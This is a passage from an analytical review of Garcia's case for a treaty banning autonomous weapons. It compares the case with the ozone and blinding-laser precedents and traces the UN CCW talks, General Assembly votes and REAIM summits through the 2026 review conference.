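A treaty must first define what it bans. This is harder for autonomous weapons than for CFC-11, which a chemist can identify by its formula, because autonomy is a matter of degree. The same anti-missile battery can fire on its crew's command or by itself. The laser protocol is a more promising model, because states defined that ban by what a weapon is designed to do. A treaty could likewise prohibit weapons designed to choose human targets without an operator's approval. That would cover less than Garcia wants but be easier to write.

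A treaty on military AI would need agreement from far more countries than could make CFCs in 1987, when a small number of chemical companies produced most of the supply. Many countries and some armed groups can now assemble drones from commercial parts. The major military powers would also have to join, since their membership gave the laser ban much of its value. Garcia acknowledges that they might not join a treaty negotiated without consensus.

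Substitutes exist for much of what autonomous weapons do. A pilot can fly an armed drone remotely, and an operator can approve targets that software suggests. These options fail when the enemy jams the radio link, as both sides in Ukraine routinely do, or when missiles arrive faster than a person can respond. A drone that loses its link must abandon the attack or finish it without an operator. Armies most want autonomy in these situations, where a human operator is a poor substitute.

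The comparison is weakest on verifying compliance. An inspector who opened a loitering munition would find a camera, a processor and an explosive charge, whether or not an operator had to approve the attack. The difference might be a single software setting, which the owner could change after the inspector left. Investigators could not easily tell from the damage either, because a missile causes the same injuries whether a person or a program selected the target. A breach would therefore not be as visible as a cluster of blinded soldiers.

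AI's civilian origin is less of an obstacle to a treaty than it seems. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* describes AI as a set of general-purpose technologies with civilian and military uses, in which the private sector drives innovation. But private companies also made CFCs, and surgeons use lasers. The ozone treaty could restrict CFCs because substitutes were available, while the laser protocol banned one military use and left civilian lasers alone. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to follow the laser protocol's approach, since no government will phase out image recognition.

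Civilian use makes verification harder. Under the chemical weapons ban, another of Garcia's precedents, inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, where they can measure what goes in and what comes out. Inspectors at a software company would have nothing equivalent to measure. Verification is harder still if the aim is to govern all military AI because, in the Australian Army Research Centre's summary of Paul Scharre's view, AI is a technology with many uses and not a weapon. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as unsuitable for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, and suggests an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications.

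Autonomous weapons do better on Garcia's own five conditions. Two are met because expert groups such as the International Committee for Robot Arms Control have advised delegates for years, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is an advocacy network with members in many countries. Urgency is more ambiguous, because a war that alarms campaigners also persuades generals they need the weapons. Precautionary frameworks exist only as voluntary principles, which states can ignore without penalty.

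Authoritative knowledge is the weakest of the five. Hundreds of experts contributed to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the latest in a series of reports to governments on how much of each gas is in the air and how it affects the ozone layer. Nobody publishes comparable measurements of autonomous weapons, such as how often they misidentify people or how their errors compare with those of soldiers. The 2015 open letter gave Garcia the opinion of thousands of researchers on what governments should do, but not measurements of this kind. An international body that collected test results and investigated accidents might help her case more than another letter, if armies would give it the data.

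Her conditions also omit what states stand to lose. They cover the people who press for a treaty and the knowledge those people bring, but not military value, substitutes or ways to detect violations. The ozone problem met her conditions and was also inexpensive to fix. Scientists and campaigners opposed blinding lasers, and hardly any generals considered them essential. Because states had little to lose in both cases, neither shows that favourable politics alone would have been enough.

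Garcia partly answers this in her paper on the commons, where she argues that states often obey international law to protect their reputations, especially when their neighbours obey it. The laser protocol supports her, because the major powers accepted its ban without inspections. But they had little to gain by cheating, whereas an autonomous weapon that keeps working under jamming could give a state a large advantage. The precedents therefore make a better case for a narrow ban on weapons that armies can do without, such as small drones that hunt people, than for the general prohibition she proposes.

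### Pytlak's review

Allison Pytlak, who runs the cyber programme at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, calls the book a significant contribution. She praises its clear account of meaningful human control and humanitarian law, and says that Garcia explains opposing views to some extent while arguing for her own. She particularly values Garcia's experience inside the negotiations, which academic authors rarely have. She also likes the book's use of precedents, having taken a similar approach in her own study of accountability in cyberspace.

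Pytlak is a sympathetic reader, so her reservations are more informative than her praise. She used to sit on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose work the book highlights, and she sees a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons as the book's central call to action. She finds the book slightly repetitive and says it sometimes presents the same concept in different ways, which can be hard on the reader. She also warns that events may make it outdated, and that readers who want a broader study of military AI may find the focus on autonomous weapons limiting.

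That last reservation has become more serious since the book appeared. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover Maven, the decision support system that American forces used against Iran. Garcia's 2025 recommendations for such systems are transparency, confidence-building measures between states, technical safeguards, and legal and ethical checks from the earliest stage of development. Governments could adopt most of these without giving up a weapon, which makes them easier to agree on than a ban, but they would not limit how quickly officers approve strikes.

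## The campaign for a treaty at the United Nations, 2014 to 2026

The treaty Garcia wants would most naturally be a sixth protocol to the CCW, the convention that already bans blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since May 2014 without starting to negotiate a protocol, largely because of how the CCW makes decisions.

### The consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Its main text is a framework, and the restrictions are in five protocols on problems such as landmines and incendiary weapons. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. They decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any party objects.

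A state that dislikes a protocol can therefore stop every other state from adopting it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The veto also covers procedure. Laura Varella, who monitors the talks for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) that Russia would confirm the rules for that November's annual meeting only if the other parties restricted what observers could do. The parties held the whole meeting informally instead.

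Many governments tolerate this because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties, so any protocol that passed would at least have overcome their objections.

### Garcia and the first decade of talks

Garcia has followed the talks from the start as an observer and adviser. Shortly before the second meeting, in April 2015, Garcia wrote that it was "not yet clear" whether the UN's governing structures were sufficient for the task.

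The same year, in *Killer Robots: Why the US Should Lead the Ban*, Garcia urged the United States to lead at the UN. She thought it had "a small window of opportunity" to stop the automation of killing before the weapons spread, and she used the spread of drones to judge how fast that could happen. Before the April meeting, the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* advised American diplomats to attend and make clear that they would support neither a ban nor a moratorium. American policy has stayed much closer to Heritage's advice. Garcia was right to worry about drones, but a government that fears losing its lead may decide to build faster instead of proposing a ban.

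Garcia testified at the UN and joined the iPRAW panel in 2017, the year the Group of Governmental Experts began work. By 2019 the group had agreed on guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The group thus accepted Garcia's concern about responsibility but didn't specify whom a court should hold responsible.

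At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the Red Cross and campaigners pushed for treaty negotiations, but the parties agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, concluded that real progress now required a process outside the CCW. Most governments preferred to try again within the CCW. In 2023 they gave the expert group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed delegates to work on the contents of a treaty without committing any government to one.

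### The two-tier approach

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, presented a draft known as the rolling text and revised it as the talks went on. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe growing support for the draft's two-tier structure. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and place limits and requirements on all others.

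The first tier adds little by itself, since using such a weapon is already unlawful. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed a stronger version, which would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and all those designed to target people. States could not then build a small drone that targets people by their body heat, whereas under the rolling text's general formula a government could argue that the drone is lawful against an isolated trench. Both versions would place a munition that attacks military trucks in the second tier and limit where and for how long it could search. Garcia's 2016 proposal to forbid delegating the authority to kill to any machine would probably rule out that munition too, because attacking a truck could kill its driver.

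The group also moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control". By 2025 most states supported "context-appropriate human control and judgment", according to Bruun and colleagues. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that humanitarian law already implicitly requires this. The United States saw it as useful guidance on how to comply, and India and Israel had reservations about the term. The new wording lets the amount of control vary with the situation, so a crew defending a ship from missiles might need very little control. Garcia's standard is much stricter, requiring a human to deliberate before any lethal action.

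The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. Human Rights Watch considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations because it describes the weapons, affirms that the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts, and delegates removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to the predictability and traceability of the weapons. They also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law alone, which undercuts Garcia's best legal argument because it relies on the other branches of international law.

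### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty have used the UN General Assembly to show how many states want one, because no state has a veto there. A draft resolution on weapons goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and some weeks later to the full Assembly, or plenary. Every UN member can vote in both, and the totals differ partly because some delegations miss one of the votes. The committee figures for 2024 and 2025 are from Stop Killer Robots (2025).

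| Resolution on autonomous weapons | First Committee: in favour | Plenary: in favour, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156 | 164, 6, 7 |

In autumn 2026, 163 states supported another resolution in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These totals have been high and fairly steady, but the United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against the 2025 one, and Israel moved from abstaining to voting against. Bruun and colleagues attribute these shifts partly to the change of American administration.

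In her 2025 chapter, Garcia confuses some of these votes. She gives the December 2023 resolution 164 votes, which was the committee count from November. She then describes a 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain as the second resolution, with 165 votes. That was also a committee count, and the plenary adopted the resolution by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. More importantly, the 2024 resolution belongs to a separate series on military AI other than autonomous weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor that series, and its next resolution passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

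Governments can support talks on military AI without wanting a weapons treaty. In 2025 Poland and Türkiye co-sponsored the resolution on military AI but abstained on the one about autonomous weapons. Counting support for the two series of resolutions together therefore overstates support for Garcia's central proposal.

The Assembly has not opened treaty negotiations in either series, but its 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Delegates could discuss police use of the weapons and their spread to armed groups, which the Geneva talks mostly leave aside. Most still preferred the CCW as the main forum.

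### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with far more support for negotiations than the previous one. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of the treaty's parties. The ICRC also backed a new protocol, warning in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of these weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck".

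Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, and delegates discussed a mandate to complete a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The opponents were fewer but could not be outvoted. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights. The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to NPR. Israel also opposed binding rules.

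The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Løvold reports that by Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some states wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, though hardly anyone seemed to know what the term meant.

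During the night, the states that wanted a treaty made repeated concessions. They accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, at first on the presumption that it would be a protocol and then without that presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates had heard that its team lacked instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The conference ended after four o'clock with a mandate to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument by 2028.

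Russia raised the last objections, so it is unclear whether the United States would have blocked the word "negotiate" if Russia had not objected. But the United States had worked against binding rules all week, and Løvold holds both countries responsible.

The loss of the word "protocol" was a greater defeat than the change of verb, which probably matters less than the headlines suggested. In 2019, at Russia's own initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted one. The Geneva mandate, however, names only an "instrument", so the parties could spend two years on a text and still disagree about whether it is legally binding.

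Officials were more positive. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) includes a Swiss foreign ministry statement that described the result as a mandate to begin drafting. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The diplomat's view seems fair, since the conference could have ended with no mandate, but every party can still veto whatever the talks produce over the next two years.

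### The summits on responsible military AI

Garcia has also worked on a second diplomatic track, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. They are open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments. The first, in The Hague, produced a call to action and created the Global Commission on which Garcia sits. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* at the second, in Seoul in September 2024. Garcia says in Northeastern Global News' *World leaders want to rein in military AI applications* that she took "a very active role" in shaping the draft. The blueprint's principles include human control, respect for international law, and weapons development that does not undermine international stability.

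The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, and South Korea launched it at a UN Security Council debate. In her 2025 chapter, Garcia recommends legal and ethical checks that continue for as long as a system is in use, and calls them a "responsibility by design framework". She also wants permanent institutions where governments, companies and other groups could exchange lessons from high-stakes uses of military AI. No single body currently oversees military AI, and she argues that the overlapping initiatives leave some uses under several sets of principles and others under none.

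Garcia values this track because small and middle-sized countries can lead it. But it has not kept the support of the major powers, even though its principles carry no penalties. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. The United States had also voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI, which only arranged three days of informal discussion.

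Promoting responsible use is compatible with seeking a ban if the two apply to different systems. A treaty could prohibit certain autonomous weapons while voluntary rules covered decision support systems. Governments also seem less prepared to regulate other military AI than autonomous weapons. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied, but only 31 replied when he asked about other military AI in 2025.

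The two aims conflict when they apply to the same weapon. If it is always wrong to let a machine decide to kill, as Garcia argues, there is no responsible way to do it. The article from Seoul reports that she wants to keep humans "in the loop" as the weapons develop, "as opposed to outright banning the technology". Those are the reporter's words, and in the same interview Garcia complains of myths that are "delaying the process of a new treaty". A treaty that required human control would reconcile the two statements but would be weaker than the ban she proposed in 2016.

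Voluntary principles also carry a tactical risk, because a government that has endorsed them can claim it has already dealt with the problem. The American proposal in Geneva would have put optional guidelines in place of a treaty. Still, the United States was resisting a ban long before the first summit, so the summits can hardly have caused its opposition.

### The routes left

States that want a treaty can wait for the CCW until 2028, ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, or meet outside the UN, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Garcia considers the General Assembly more inclusive and says it would need only a two-thirds majority. But she concedes that this route "may fail to get the major military powers' buy-in".

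The Assembly has adopted a blocked treaty before. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. There is no finished text on autonomous weapons, so negotiations would take longer, but the negotiators could restore what Russia and the United States cut in September, including the references to other branches of international law. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the Assembly also set in motion, is a less encouraging precedent because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

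Supporters of a treaty without the major powers can point to the mine ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did. Most producers stopped making the mines, legal trade in them almost ended, and the United States largely stopped using them. A treaty on autonomous weapons might work similarly through the arms market. If most European countries required an operator to approve attacks on people, a manufacturer that wanted to sell there would have to build that step in. Countries that fight alongside treaty members might also face pressure to change their own practice.

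The same ban also shows how such a norm can weaken. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, then left the treaty because they thought they might need the mines. A new treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same kind of pressure from the start, because armies already want these weapons for use where signals are jammed. Violations would also be harder to detect than minefields. A treaty without the major powers would therefore probably influence what many countries buy and sell, but have little effect on a war between Russia and a neighbour.

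Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thinks the debate has focused too much on whether to have a treaty, a mentality he calls "ban or bust" in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. His research with a colleague found that policymakers were weighing many more options. They differ over how restrictive the rules should be, whether to cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm, and whether to proceed all at once or in steps. He argues that political declarations and guidance on existing law can influence behaviour and prepare the way for later treaties. He admits that a more open discussion might reveal deeper disagreement.

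Blanchard is right that a non-binding text can be useful. An agreed list of the checks a commander must make before launching an autonomous weapon would give courts and military lawyers something to cite. But the choice between binding and non-binding rules is partly real. In Geneva, the states in favour of a treaty offered the kind of mixed instrument he has in mind, with binding and non-binding parts, and Russia still refused to negotiate it. Some governments object to any process that might end in binding rules, so offering them more options will not satisfy them.

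His step-by-step approach also takes time, and waiting for the CCW can delay action elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues observed that states were cautious about acting in other forums during the expert group's last mandate. Under the new mandate, states have the same reason to wait until 2028.
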